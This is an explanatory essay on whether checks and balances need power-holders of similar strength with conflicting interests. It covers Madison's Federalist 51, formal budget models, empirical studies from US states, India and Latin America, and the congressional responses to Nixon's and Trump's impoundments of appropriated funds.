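# Do checks and balances need power-holders of similar strength with conflicting interests?

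## Madison's argument and the two conditions it depends on

Checks and balances are arrangements that let one part of a government stop, undo or punish what another part does. Under the United States Constitution, the president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Senate can reject the president's nominees, and Congress can impeach the president and remove him from office. Courts can refuse to apply a law that conflicts with the Constitution. Most democracies have similar arrangements. The standard explanation of why they work comes from James Madison (1788) in *The Federalist 51*, a newspaper essay written during the debate over whether the American states should ratify the Constitution.

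Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, thought that written limits on power do not enforce themselves. They last when the people in each office are able to resist the people in the others and have something to gain by doing so. If either condition is missing, the limits may have very little effect. The argument applies just as well outside Congress and the presidency, to the allies around a dictator, to a British cabinet that leads the parliament meant to hold it to account, and lately to AI agents whose operators set them to watch one another.

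Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguishes checks and balances from the separation of powers, which people often confuse. Separation of powers means that different bodies make laws, judge cases and run the administration. Checks and balances mean that one body's action ordinarily needs another's agreement, so the other can block it. A third principle, division of power, is only that no one person, group or agency should hold too much power. A country would have complete separation without checks if its legislature, executive and judges each kept strictly to their own work and had no way to restrain one another, an arrangement Madison thought would fail.

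### What Madison wrote

After independence, most states wrote constitutions that sharply separated the powers of the legislature, governor and courts, and relied on the text to keep them apart. Madison had watched this fail, and in *Federalist 48* he called the written limits "parchment barriers" that state legislatures were overstepping. He argued that legislatures were the offenders because their powers are wide and vaguely defined. A legislature can hide a grab for power inside a complicated bill, and it may be genuinely hard to say whether the bill goes too far. Legislatures also levy taxes and influence the pay of everyone else in government, which makes the other branches dependent on them. Governors and judges have narrower jobs, so people would notice at once if they overstepped.

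The remedy in *The Federalist 51* works through the people who hold the offices. Madison argued that each department should have a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. He made an exception for judges, because the work takes special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. He also argued that the president and the judges should not depend on Congress for their salaries.

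Those rules keep officials independent but give them no reason to challenge one another. So Madison added what he called the "great security", which is to give the people who run each department "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist encroachment by the others. The means are legal powers such as the veto. The motive is self-interest: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." If a senator's own standing rises and falls with the powers of the Senate, he will defend those powers for selfish reasons, and the public benefits without having to rely on his virtue.

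Madison had made the same split a week earlier in *The Federalist 46*, where he compared the "disposition" (willingness) and "faculty" (ability) of the state and federal governments to resist each other. He thought disposition favored the states, since voters felt closer to them and congressmen would arrive in the capital with local loyalties. On faculty, he argued that no country could keep more than about one person in a hundred under arms, which for the United States meant a standing army of 25,000 to 30,000. The states could put nearly half a million militiamen against it. That is a ratio of sixteen to one or better, but only if the states act together. Madison expected that they would, because a serious federal encroachment would alarm all of them at once.

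### Unequal departments

Madison's argument does not require the two sides to be equally strong. He wrote that it is impossible to give every department "an equal power of self defence", because in a republic the legislature necessarily predominates. He wanted defences in proportion to the danger of attack, so he proposed splitting the legislature into two houses, with different modes of election and as little connection between them as possible, and fortifying the weaker department.

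Madison doubted that the president should rely on an absolute veto, though it seemed the obvious defense. A president might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Madison suggested instead some link between the president and the weaker house of the legislature, so that this house would support the president's rights without abandoning those of its own branch. Although the essay is famous for its argument about rivalry, here Madison was counting on a partial alliance between the president and a house that was supposed to check him, to make up for the president's weakness.

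The view that a balance needs equals with opposed interests was circulating at the time, and its clearest statement came from a critic who thought such a balance was unworkable. Samuel Bryan's *Centinel I* (1787), an attack on the Constitution, appeared in a Philadelphia newspaper four months before Madison's essay. Bryan was arguing against John Adams, who wanted three powers to hold each other in equilibrium. Bryan wrote that this would require three co-equal orders, with matching weight in society and interests so distinct that no two would combine to destroy the third. He said that Adams had not found a single example in history, and that such a system would not survive a day if somebody did build one. People differ so much in talent and industry, he argued, that one body would soon pull ahead, and each gain in power would help it gain more. He preferred a single elected chamber with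 short terms and compulsory rotation, so that voters would always know whom to blame.

Bryan's argument works well against Adams but less well against Madison, who never relied on equality. But its claim that gains lead to further gains is a problem for Madison too, because a defence in proportion to the present danger will become too small if the stronger side's lead keeps growing.

### Kinds of strength, and conflict of interest

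A check is a power of one office-holder or body to stop, undo or punish an act of another. Parity means that the checker and the checked have roughly equal power. Their interests diverge when the checker gains something by stopping the other's abuse.

Power-holders must be similar in several kinds of strength, because an office can be strong in one way and weak in another. Constitutions list legal powers, such as vetoes, budgets and impeachment, but an office can have legal powers without the force to back them up. In *The Federalist 78*, Hamilton (1788) observed that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while judges have neither and must rely on the executive even to make their rulings effective. A supreme court can therefore have the legal power to annul a president's actions but no means of its own to stop him.

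Power-holders also differ in speed and in the ability to act as one. Hamilton (1788), in *The Federalist 70*, argued for a single president because one person will show more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any group, and these qualities fade as the number of people grows. He wanted a legislature to be slow, since quick decisions there do more harm than good. As a result, the executive can act while the legislature is still deliberating. Secrecy also gives the executive an advantage in information, the last kind of strength. A legislature that does not know what the executive has done, or what it costs, is in a poor position to object. So a president may have weaker legal powers than Congress but far more force, speed and knowledge, and adding these up into one score would be a mistake.

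In his essay, Hamilton also warned about checkers who want the same things as the person they check. Several states surrounded their governors with a council, believing that power is safer in many hands. Hamilton thought six to a dozen members was the worst size for a council. An artful leader could easily unite their interests, and a group like that is more dangerous than one man, who has fewer allies and attracts more suspicion. Sharing decisions also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. In New York, where the governor shared appointments with a council, some scandalous appointments were made. The governor blamed the council, the council blamed his nominations, and the public never found out who was responsible. On this view, adding people to a decision gives protection only when there are enough of them, or they differ enough, to make it hard for them to unite.

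*Of the Independency of Parliament*, which the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote decades before the American debate, describes the reverse case, restraint without anything like equal strength. The House of Commons could have taken over the rest of the British constitution, because it alone could grant the king money and could attach conditions to each grant that took away his powers one by one. Hume argued that members' individual interests kept the House from doing so. The Crown had many offices to give away, and enough members held or hoped for one that the majority would have lost by the change.

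His opponents called this corruption, and they had a point, since a member who lives off the Crown's favours is a poor check on the Crown. Hume accepted that the dependence could go too far and said only that some degree of it was necessary. His example shows that the interests of the members who cast the votes matter, rather than those of the House as a whole, which had every reason to expand its power.

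### Magill's objection to "balance"

Elizabeth Magill, then a law professor at the University of Virginia, used a similar observation to criticize the field's entire vocabulary. In *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law*, Magill (2001) argued that anyone claiming a new law upsets the balance between Congress and the president would have to know what the right distribution of power is, what the current distribution is, and how the law would change it. She thought nobody could answer any of these questions, or ever would.

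Counting how often each branch gets its way when they clash is not a reliable measure of their relative power. A period with no clashes gives nothing to count, and it may be quiet because one branch is so dominant that the others have stopped trying. The results can also be mixed, as when a president has three out of four vetoes upheld while Congress ignores everything he proposes. The legal scholar Martin Flaherty had argued that the executive became the most dangerous branch once Congress began handing broad rule-making authority to government agencies. Magill replied that Flaherty had shown that the executive did more than before, but not that it beat Congress more often.

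Predicting the effect of a change in powers is no easier. If the Senate lost its power to reject nominees and treaties, the president might go on consulting senators much as before, because he would still need their votes for his legislation.

Her most basic objection was that a branch is not a single actor with a single interest. The Department of Agriculture looks after farmers, and so do the agriculture committees of the House and Senate. If Congress passed a farm subsidy that the president disliked, his own Secretary of Agriculture would urge him to sign it. Where the president and the Senate do differ consistently, Magill thought the most likely cause was ideology, as when rival parties control them, and those differences change with elections.

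She saw little chance of officials colluding to concentrate power, because it is already spread among so many of them, with such different constituencies.

She is right that "balance" does not name a quantity anyone can measure. But we can often answer narrower questions, such as whether a committee can get a particular document, whether anyone will carry out a court's order, or what a particular senator loses by voting against the president. Those answers are enough to judge parity and divergence case by case. Her optimism looks weaker, because it depends on officials continuing to have varied incentives, and Hume had already described how one patron with enough jobs to distribute can align many people's incentives.

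### When does a checker act?

A small inequality helps to keep means and motives apart. It is an illustrative device made up for the purpose, with no data behind it, and should not pass for a finding. Let *p* be the chance that resistance succeeds, *B* what the checker gains by stopping the act, and *c* the cost of trying. The checker acts when

*p* × *B* > *c*

The units are arbitrary. Suppose that resistance has an even chance, that success is worth 10, and that trying costs 2.

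| Situation | *p* | *B* | *c* | *p* × *B* | Does the checker act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and opposed | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Shared loyalty cuts the gain | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Weakness cuts the chance | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Weak, but resisting is cheap | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |

Strength and conflict of interest can substitute for each other up to a point. A checker who gains 10 from success and loses 2 by resisting needs only a better than one-in-five chance of success for resistance to be worthwhile, which is far short of equal strength. One who gains only 3 needs a better than two-in-three chance. If either the chance of success (*p*) or the gain (*B*) is zero, no amount of the other will help. Reducing what the checker loses by resisting, for instance by protecting their job or salary, can make resistance worthwhile without making the checker any stronger.

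The inequality leaves out several things. A checker can have reason to act and still usually lose, as the one in the bottom row does nine times in ten. Whether that restrains anybody depends on what the other side stands to lose when it is beaten, since a one-in-ten risk of prison deters much more than a one-in-ten risk of embarrassment. The three quantities also affect each other. A powerful opponent lowers *p* and can usually raise *c* by retaliating. For Madison's states, *p* depends on how many others resist, because a state that resists alone will probably lose and one that resists alongside twelve others will probably win, so each has to guess what the rest will do. The gain and the cost also fall on individuals, as Hume saw. A legislator who defies the president bears the whole cost himself and shares the benefit with several hundred colleagues. The inequality also applies only if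 the checker knows about the abuse.

So the inequality is a guess about how office-holders behave, and it has to be tested against the cases. If it is right, checks should sometimes hold between very unequal parties and sometimes fail between parties of similar strength who want the same thing.

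## A formal model: a president and a legislature share a budget

Madison explained what a check needs, but not how to measure the public's gain from one. Two centuries later, economists tried to measure it with a model of a shared budget. They assumed that office-holders will take public money for themselves whenever they benefit from doing so. The economists called these takings "rents", which include theft, padded contracts and jobs for friends.

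The best-known version is Persson, Roland and Tabellini's *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). It treats a constitution as an incomplete contract, which assigns powers without specifying how officials will use them. Elections are the main protection against abuse, but they are not enough. Checks and balances add protection when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and neither can make policy without the other's agreement.

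The arithmetic below simplifies their argument and uses invented numbers. The first case has one ruler, the second adds another body, and in the third the two agree.

### One ruler and the voters

Suppose a single ruler controls a public income of *y* each year. Voters see how much of it he takes for himself (his rents) and re-elect him as long as his rents are no more than *r*.

He can take the whole of *y* this year and lose office for good, or he can take *r* every year and stay. Money that comes later is worth less to him, so he multiplies next year's rents by a discount factor *β*, a number between 0 and 1, and the following year's by *β*². The value of staying is

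*r* + *βr* + *β*²*r* + … = *r* / (1 − *β*)

He keeps to the rule only if this is at least *y*, which means that the voters have to allow him

*r* = (1 − *β*)*y*

If *y* is 100 and *β* is 0.8, they must allow him rents of 20 a year. If they allowed him only 10, staying would be worth 50 to him, so he would take the 100 and leave. A more patient ruler accepts less, and with a *β* of 0.95 the rents fall to 5. A ruler who expects to lose office soon whatever he does has a low *β*, so they must allow him higher rents.

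The voters' threat to dismiss the ruler is believable because the next one will be just like him, so they lose nothing by replacing him. The threat also depends on voters seeing what he took. The variable *y* should be read as the money he could take, which in most countries is much less than the whole budget.

### Two bodies, one purse

Now suppose a president and a legislature can each draw on the same budget of 100 without the other's consent. This is separation of powers without checks, and it leaves voters worse off than a single ruler would.

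Suppose that the voters allow each body *r*. If one of them breaks the rule, it can take everything the other has left, which is *y* − *r*. Each will behave only if *r* / (1 − *β*) is at least *y* − *r*, and solving this for *r* gives

*r* = (1 − *β*)*y* / (2 − *β*)

With the same numbers, each body takes about 16.7. The total is 33 instead of 20 because the voters now pay two office-holders to leave the same money alone. Either could take most of it, so each needs nearly as large a reward as the single ruler did.

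Economists call this a common pool problem, after shared pastures and fisheries that everyone overuses. *Separation of powers and accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997), a companion paper, warns that separating powers can hurt voters if it creates such a problem. Madison worried that if the branches had no control over one another, one would take over the rest, but in this model the public loses even though the branches stay equal.

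### When both must agree

To turn the second body into a check, the constitution has to change what each body can do alone. In the three economists' work, one body decides how much to raise in taxes and another decides how to spend it. A simple version has three rules:

1. The president sets the total amount of rents in the budget, by setting taxes above what public services cost.
2. The legislature decides how to split that total between itself and the president.
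3. The president can refuse the split. The government then runs on a stopgap budget, from which each body can take 10 and no more.

Suppose voters re-elect both bodies only if total rents are 4 or less, and each body takes 2. Staying in office is then worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 to each. A body that refuses to agree also gets 10, because it takes 10 from the stopgap budget and then loses the election, so neither gains by refusing.

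The president could instead set the total at 100. But the legislature writes the split, and it needs only his consent. He would get 10 by refusing, so the legislature offers him 10 and keeps 90. Since he gains nothing from a larger total, even a slight regard for his voters is enough to stop him from raising it. The legislature cannot raise it without him.

The public loses 4 a year, compared with 20 under one ruler and 33 under two bodies that draw freely.

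| Arrangement | Rents each year | Left for the public |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20 | 80 |
| Two bodies, each drawing freely | 33 | 67 |
| Two bodies that must agree | 4 | 96 |
| The same two bodies, colluding | 20 | 80 |

This result depends heavily on the rules for making proposals and for what happens when the two bodies fail to agree. If the president could set the total and also write the split, he would keep the 90 himself and want the total as high as possible. If each body can take *d* under the stopgap budget when they fail to agree, the voters have to allow total rents of 2(1 − *β*)*d*. This is zero when *d* is zero and 4 when *d* is 10. When *d* is 50, each body can take half the money in a deadlock, and total rents are 20 again, so the second body does not reduce them.

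Conflicting interests also help voters learn what officials know. Persson and his co-authors argue that separated powers can reveal information that officials have and voters do not. For instance, a president who gets nothing from a padded budget has no reason to support the legislature's inflated account of what a road costs.

### The weaker body, and what collusion does

The model doesn't require the two bodies to be equally strong. The companion paper is explicit about this, describing voters who play one body against the other by "aligning the interest of the weaker body with their own". In the example, the weaker body is the president. He would get only a tenth of the spoils if the two raided the budget together, so the voters need to offer him little to win him over. A stronger president who could insist on half would be less likely to protect the budget, since he would gain 50 from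 a raid and lose an office worth 10.

Madison treated inequality between the branches as a problem to compensate for, but in the model some inequality is useful. The weaker branch must still have one power that the stronger cannot get around. Here the weaker branch is the president, and his power is control of the total budget. If the legislature could override him and raise the total itself, his good intentions would make no difference.

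Collusion eliminates the gain. Each body gets 10 by staying honest, but a raid would bring in 100, which they could split equally for 50 each. The only obstacle is that the legislature writes the split last and has no reason to keep an earlier promise. If it can make a promise that the president trusts, the two behave like one ruler, and voters must again allow rents of 20.

So anything that makes such promises reliable weakens the check. A shared party can do this, because its members expect to deal with one another for years, and so can a government that needs the continuing support of a parliamentary majority. In an earlier version of the companion paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1996) say that separated powers can also work in parliamentary democracies, but that the rules for appointing governments must be designed to prevent collusion.

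In a later paper by the same three economists, *Comparative Politics and Public Finance* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997), the parliamentary system has more waste and higher taxes than the presidential one because its majority sticks together. It also provides more of the public goods that everybody needs, which the presidential system underprovides. Dividing a government may therefore reduce public goods along with waste, and voters could reasonably prefer either system.

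### Evidence from US states

American states are a good test because governors have different legal powers and often face a legislature controlled by the other party. *Separation of Powers and the Size of Government in the U.S. States* (De Magalhães and Ferrero, 2012) uses both kinds of variation. Most governors have a line-item veto, which lets them strike out or trim single items in a budget. A minority have only a block veto, like the US president's, and must accept or reject the whole bill.

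Their model builds on the principle from the one above, that the body that sets taxes should not also keep the extra money (be the "residual claimant"). State legislatures approve both taxes and spending, so formally the two powers are not separated. The line-item veto separates them by letting the governor cut any money the legislature sends to places the governor does not care about.

Suppose the legislative majority looks after the districts that elected it, and the governor looks after the districts that voted for him. The legislature proposes a sum for each district, and the governor can only reduce it. He cuts spending on every district outside his own support to zero, because he sees it only as a cost to the taxpayer. For the same reason, the legislature proposes nothing for districts outside its majority. Only districts that backed both the majority and the governor receive money,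 and the more of these districts there are, the higher the tax.

For example, suppose there are 100 districts, the governor won 55 of them, and all the voters who split their tickets did so in the same direction, as in the model.

| Seats held by the governor's party | Who controls the legislature | Districts in both camps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The other party, with 70 | 25 |
| 45 | The other party, with 55 | 10 |
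| 49 | The other party, with 51 | 6 |
| 51 | The governor's party, with 51 | 51 |
| 55 | The governor's party, with 55 | 55 |

Two extra seats for the governor's party raise the overlap from 6 districts to 51, so taxes should jump when government changes from divided to unified. Taxes should also rise slowly as an opposition majority grows, because a very large majority has to include many districts that also voted for the governor, and the two sides want the same thing for those districts. This prediction is odd, since one might expect a bigger opposition to be a stronger check.

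De Magalhães and Ferrero looked for this pattern in state tax data. They let the relation between taxes and the governor's legislative support take any shape, while controlling for fixed differences between states and between years. They also used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. A state where the governor's party holds 49 percent of the seats is probably much like one where it holds 51 percent, apart from who controls the legislature, so a gap in taxes between them probably comes from the change in control. They found both the curved relation and the jump, and concluded that budgetary separation of powers is effective only where the governor has a line-item veto and is not aligned with the legislature.

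This fits the inequality in the previous section. A governor with a line-item veto has little reason to use it against a friendly legislature. A governor who faces a hostile legislature with only a block veto has reason to use it, but he cannot reject the spending he opposes without also rejecting the spending he wants. Even a governor who does restrain the legislature is much less powerful than it is, because he can cut spending but never add it, and in most states two-thirds of both chambers can override him.

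The study measures taxes, though, not rents. Lower taxes may mean less waste, or that a town did not get its school. De Magalhães and Ferrero assume that the parties have no fixed preference about the size of government, and they cite several studies that found no effect of party on it. If that assumption is wrong for some states, ideology may explain part of the difference in taxes. The effect is also limited to small changes in taxes, because most state revenue is already committed to particular uses and tax levels moved little over the period.

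### Evidence from India

A natural experiment in India provides more direct evidence on rents and holds the strength of the checkers constant. Indian states are divided into administrative blocks, each run by an official who grants permits and carries out public projects. State legislators have no direct authority over this official, but they can influence his transfers and promotion. An independent commission draws electoral boundaries to equalize populations, without regard to the blocks. Some blocks therefore fall entirely within one legislator's constituency, while others are split between several legislators who must deal with the same official.

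Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth*, compared villages on either side of the border between blocks split among several legislators and blocks with only one. In split blocks, 3 percent more firms started up, employment was 5 percent higher, and brightness at night, a common measure of economic activity, was 7 percent higher. The effect grew with the number of legislators. When India redrew its constituencies in 2008, new firms increased by 1.1 to 1.6 percent in blocks that went from one legislator to several, and fell by 0.7 to 1.0 percent in blocks that went the other way.

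The result could easily have gone the other way. Economists have long worried about "multiple grabbing hands", where a business needs permission from several officials and each demands a bribe. Suppose that 100 firms would open if permits were free, and that each unit added to the total bribe deters one of them. A single official who wants to collect as much as possible charges 50, and 50 firms open. If two officials each control a permit and set their bribes separately, each charges about 33. Each firm that opens then pays about 67, only about 33 firms open, and the two officials together collect less than the single official did.

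In that case the firms would be better off if the two officials colluded, because they would agree to charge 50. Having rivals in office helps the public when each can see what the other is doing and stop or expose it, but not when each can only add another charge.

Legislators in split blocks seem to be in that position. They attend block meetings with the same official and can watch one another deal with him. Where they come from different parties, each can win votes by exposing the other, and the rise in new firms was significantly larger in blocks where the legislators' parties were rivals. The legislators hold the same office with the same powers, so this comparison isolates conflict of interest better than most.

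Dutta and colleagues also used the sworn asset statements that Indian candidates must file to compare how much richer winners and runners-up became during a term. The winners' advantage was smaller in constituencies with more split blocks. Permits also came through faster there, and a smaller share of new firms had owners of the politician's caste. When a block changed from one legislator to several, cost overruns on rural roads fell substantially. Dutta and colleagues call the evidence on checks suggestive because the boundaries are close to random but each seat's winning party is not.

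### Buying the second vote

Requiring a second approval can also make corruption worse. *Checks and Balances and Vote Buying in Legislatures* (Nakaguma, 2020) models two groups of voters, each represented by one legislator. A randomly chosen legislator proposes how to divide the public money, and the other must approve the proposal. If the other rejects it, the existing division stays in place.

The proposer can win the other politician's approval by offering more to that politician's voters. Rents are then lower and the division fairer, much as defenders of checks hope. But he can also leave those voters with little and pay their legislator directly. Total rents are then higher than they would be with no check, because there are two politicians to satisfy. The proposer's own voters may approve, since bribing one legislator costs them less than sharing with half the country.

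Nakaguma found that buying votes is more likely when society is more polarized, when the existing division is more unequal, and when legislators care less about keeping their seats. The polarization result counts against the idea that more conflict always makes a better check. When two groups of voters want very different things, a compromise requires large concessions, which makes a bribe more attractive. The bribe leaves the voters as divided as before but gives their representatives a common interest, much as the Crown's offices did for members of parliament in Hume's account.

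The example comes from Brazil. In June 2005 a party leader, Roberto Jefferson, said that the treasurer of the governing Workers' Party was offering congressmen a monthly allowance (*mensalão* in Portuguese). He put the amount for his own party at about 30,000 reais (then roughly 12,000 dollars) a month per deputy. Investigators found that the money came largely from state companies through inflated or fictitious advertising contracts. It went to centre parties whose leaders influenced about 175 votes, more than a third of Congress. President Lula denied knowing of the scheme, and investigators never directly implicated him.

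Lula's approval fell by 15 points among better-off voters and by only 8 among the poor, many of whom benefited from his social programs. He won re-election in 2006 with 60.8 percent of the vote. The simple budget model assumes that voters dismiss anyone who takes too much, but these voters also cared about what the government did for them.

### Why voters remove checks

Voters in several Latin American countries have chosen to weaken checks on their presidents, which is puzzling if checks protect the public. In December 1999, 72 percent of those voting in Venezuela approved a constitution that replaced two legislative chambers with one and moved powers to President Hugo Chávez. In September 2008, 64 percent of voters in Ecuador gave President Rafael Correa control of monetary policy and the power to suspend the legislature. In January 2009, 61 percent in Bolivia approved a constitution that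 strengthened President Evo Morales.

*Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) explains this with a model in which a poor majority elects a president who cares partly about his own income and partly about the poor. Without checks, he decides everything. With checks, the legislature can redirect any rents he sets aside, so he sets none aside, just as supporters of checks promise.

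The trouble is that a rich and well-organized minority may be able to bribe him to drop the redistribution that the poor want, and an honest salary leaves him easier to bribe. The president values

*α* · *v*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − *α*) · *U*

where *R* is his rents, *b* is a bribe, *U* is the welfare of his own group and *α* is the weight he puts on money. The function *v* rises more and more slowly, so each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty.

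The square root is an example of such a function. A bribe of 21 raises the satisfaction of a president with rents of 100 from 10 units to 11, and that of a president with no rents from zero to about 4.6. If betraying his voters lowers a president's satisfaction by 2 units, the first rejects the bribe and the second accepts it. Acemoglu and colleagues say that checks make politicians "cheaper to buy", and that poor voters may sensibly tolerate a president who enriches himself if that keeps the rich from buying his support.

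On this account, we should expect voters to remove checks when the elite is well organized, inequality is high, and a lot of taxable income is available to redistribute. The argument is meant for countries with weak institutions, where bribery and lobbying are a serious danger. It also shows that the president and the legislature may be the wrong pair to compare, because a president whom the legislature properly checks can still be far weaker than a rich outside group, and the constitution gives nobody the job of checking that group.

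The case evidence supports the model's claim about elites better than its claim that checks make politicians cheaper to bribe. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2011) quote Chávez attacking a democracy that "only responds to the interests of the oligarchical sectors", and describe Correa's complaints about *el maletín*, the suitcase that carries the bribes. But as they acknowledge, none of the presidents said that checks had made bribery cheaper. A leader who wants more power also has reason to blame an oligarchy, whether or not one is obstructing him.

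*Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2023) raises a different objection. Fear of a president in the pay of the rich does not explain well the cases in which equally popular presidents weakened checks to carry out reforms that the rich firmly supported. Carlos Menem did so in Argentina in the 1990s. In Peru, 71 percent of people polled backed Alberto Fujimori when he closed Congress in 1992.

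Their own explanation is gridlock. The president wants a reform and the legislature blocks it. Voters do not know whether the reform is good, only that it is good with probability *q*. They can keep the checks, which means no reform and no rents, or give the president special powers, which means reform and rents of *r*. If the president would propose the reform in any case and the legislature would block it in any case, their positions tell the voters nothing. Special powers are then worth

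*a*(2*q* − 1) − *r*

to the voters, where *a* is how much they care about getting the policy right. With *a* at 10 and *r* at 2, they should hand over the powers only if the reform has a better than 60 percent chance of being good.

Voters should reason differently if one side is unbiased. When a legislature blocks only bad reforms, voters can infer from its opposition that the reform is bad, so they should keep the checks. The three economists tested these predictions in a laboratory, where subjects chose between the two rules in 14 scenarios. As predicted, subjects gave up the checks more often when there was gridlock over a promising reform. But they also did so when the reform was probably harmful, and even when an unbiased legislature was blocking it for good reason, although this reduced their own payoffs. Subjects who had made mistakes elsewhere in the experiment were no more likely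 to do this than the others.

In the model in *Separation of powers with ideological parties* (Forteza and Pereyra, 2021), voters have a less drastic way out of gridlock. Those who want a reform can give the president a majority in the legislature, so polarization need not lead to gridlock, as Forteza and Pereyra (2019) explain in an earlier version. This keeps the legislature's powers intact, but the majority has much less reason to use them against the president. Politicians and voters in the model care about policy as well as rents. Checks make a majority of voters better off where politics is highly polarized and one side dominates elections, because they both discipline politicians and help voters choose better ones. Checks may leave voters worse off if most rents go undetected and reform is not pressing.

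The laboratory results suggest that voters do not always insist on that remedy. Subjects had to say in every scenario whether there was gridlock, which may have made some of them more likely to favor special powers. But that question was a mild prompt compared with what voters hear from a president whose program is stuck in the legislature.

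## Congress and the spending power: Nixon in 1974, Trump in 2025 and 2026

In the budget model, the legislature writes the split and the president can only accept or refuse it. The US Constitution similarly bars money from leaving the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law, but the executive branch makes the payments. A president who dislikes a program can therefore sign the bill that funds it and then withhold the money, which is called impoundment. This gives him a kind of line-item veto that Congress has not granted.

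In the early 1970s, Richard Nixon withheld money that Congress had appropriated on a large scale, and Donald Trump did so on a larger scale in 2025 and 2026. Congress responded to Nixon with a law that almost every member supported. That law is still in force, but Congress has done very little about Trump.

### Nixon and the 1974 Act

Presidents had impounded, or held back, appropriated money since the early nineteenth century. Nixon was unusual in how much he withheld and in using impoundment against programs he had failed to stop by other means. In 1972, Congress overrode his veto of a clean-water law, and he then withheld more than half of the money it provided for the first two years. At a news conference in January 1973 he claimed a "constitutional right" to impound, which surprised scholars and members of Congress, according to Fisher's *Impoundment of Funds*. A Senate subcommittee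 had counted more than $12 billion in withheld funds in 1971. The total eventually reached about $18 billion, or roughly $118 billion in today's money, according to Kriner's *Not with a Bang but a Whimper* (2026).

Both houses passed bills against impoundment in 1973. They then combined the issue with a wider reform of how Congress writes its budget and voted on the final version in June 1974.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes | No |
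|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 10, 1973 | Senate | Pass controls on impoundment | 66 | 24 |
| July 25, 1973 | House | Let either house stop an impoundment, and cap total spending | 254 | 164 |
| December 5, 1973 | House | Delete the impoundment controls from the budget bill | 107 | 295 |
| June 18, 1974 | House | Approve the final bill | 401 | 6 |
| June 21, 1974 | Senate | Approve the final bill | 75 | 0 |

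The June totals show that both parties supported the bill. Democrats had won 243 House seats in 1972 and Republicans 192, and a few seats had changed hands since. Even if every Democrat voted yes, about 150 of the 401 yes votes must have come from Republicans. At most six Republicans voted no. The Senate had 56 Democrats and two members from neither major party, so at least 17 Republicans voted for the bill, and none voted against it.

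The 401 to 6 vote also reflected support for the budget committees and the Congressional Budget Office, which the bill set up and many members wanted for other reasons. The House vote of July 1973 is a better guide to how contested impoundment was. Voteview's archive of congressional roll calls records 164 members opposing that bill (*93rd Congress > House > Vote 277*). Nixon was also much weaker by the summer of 1974, when defying him carried very little political risk for a Republican. He signed the Act on July 12, and two weeks later the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment over Watergate, with six of its 17 Republicans voting for it. He resigned in August.

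The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 gives a president two lawful ways to hold money back. He can defer spending, for instance to prepare for contingencies, but he must release the money in time for agencies to use it before the fiscal year ends on September 30. Or he can ask Congress to cancel the money permanently (a rescission). Congress then has 45 days to approve the request under a fast procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If it does not approve, he must spend the money.

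So Congress gets its way by doing nothing. In the budget model, much depends on what happens when two bodies fail to agree, and the Act sets that outcome in Congress's favor.

### Frozen funds and the pocket rescission

On January 27, 2025, a week after Trump's second inauguration, the White House budget office sent agencies a memo telling them to freeze grants until officials had checked them against the president's new orders. The office withdrew the memo two days later, but the administration kept withholding money. By that summer it had closed whole agencies, including the one that ran most foreign aid, and had frozen or canceled more than $400 billion. Kriner took that figure from a tally by Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, who had an incentive to report a large number. Even half that amount would far exceed what Nixon withheld, adjusted for inflation.

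Trump used the lawful route once in 2025. In June he asked Congress to rescind $9.4 billion, mostly from foreign aid and public broadcasting. Republicans controlled both houses and approved nearly all of it, sparing $400 million for an AIDS program. The request covered about 2 percent of the money at stake, and the administration chose not to submit the rest to Congress.

In August 2025 the administration tried to get around the Act by asking Congress to rescind another $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ran out. Officials call this a "pocket rescission". If it is lawful, it reverses the Act's default, because the money goes unspent when Congress does nothing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, says it is illegal. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations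 Committee, called it "a clear violation of the law" and said she would work with Democrats to put new safeguards into the next spending bills. Aid groups sued and won in a lower court, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money while the case continued.

The administration used a pocket rescission again a year later, this time for about $800 million in 11 accounts. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, it notified Congress on September 25, 2026, five days before the money expired and after the House had left Washington. The center, a research institute critical of the cuts, points out that the government had defended the first pocket rescission in court as part of a "dialogue" between the branches, which is hard to reconcile with sending a request when the House is not there to answer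 it.

Some Republicans objected again. Political Wire's *Republicans Scheme to Defy Trump On Spending* (2026) quotes a Politico report that lawmakers were "fuming" and planning how to prevent a repeat. Senate Democrats failed to pass a bill blocking the cancellation, and Talking Points Memo's *Republican Senator Greenlights Russ Vought’s Latest Impoundment* attributes the failure to a Republican senator. (Russell Vought is Trump's budget director.) The funds expired on September 30.

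### Tariffs without a vote

The Constitution also gives Congress the power to tax imports. Congress has delegated parts of that power to presidents, usually on condition that officials first investigate and find some harm. Trump relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency he has declared. The Act doesn't mention tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose one. In February 2025 Trump used it to order tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April on goods from nearly every trading partner. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that his tariffs could raise $3.3 trillion over ten years.

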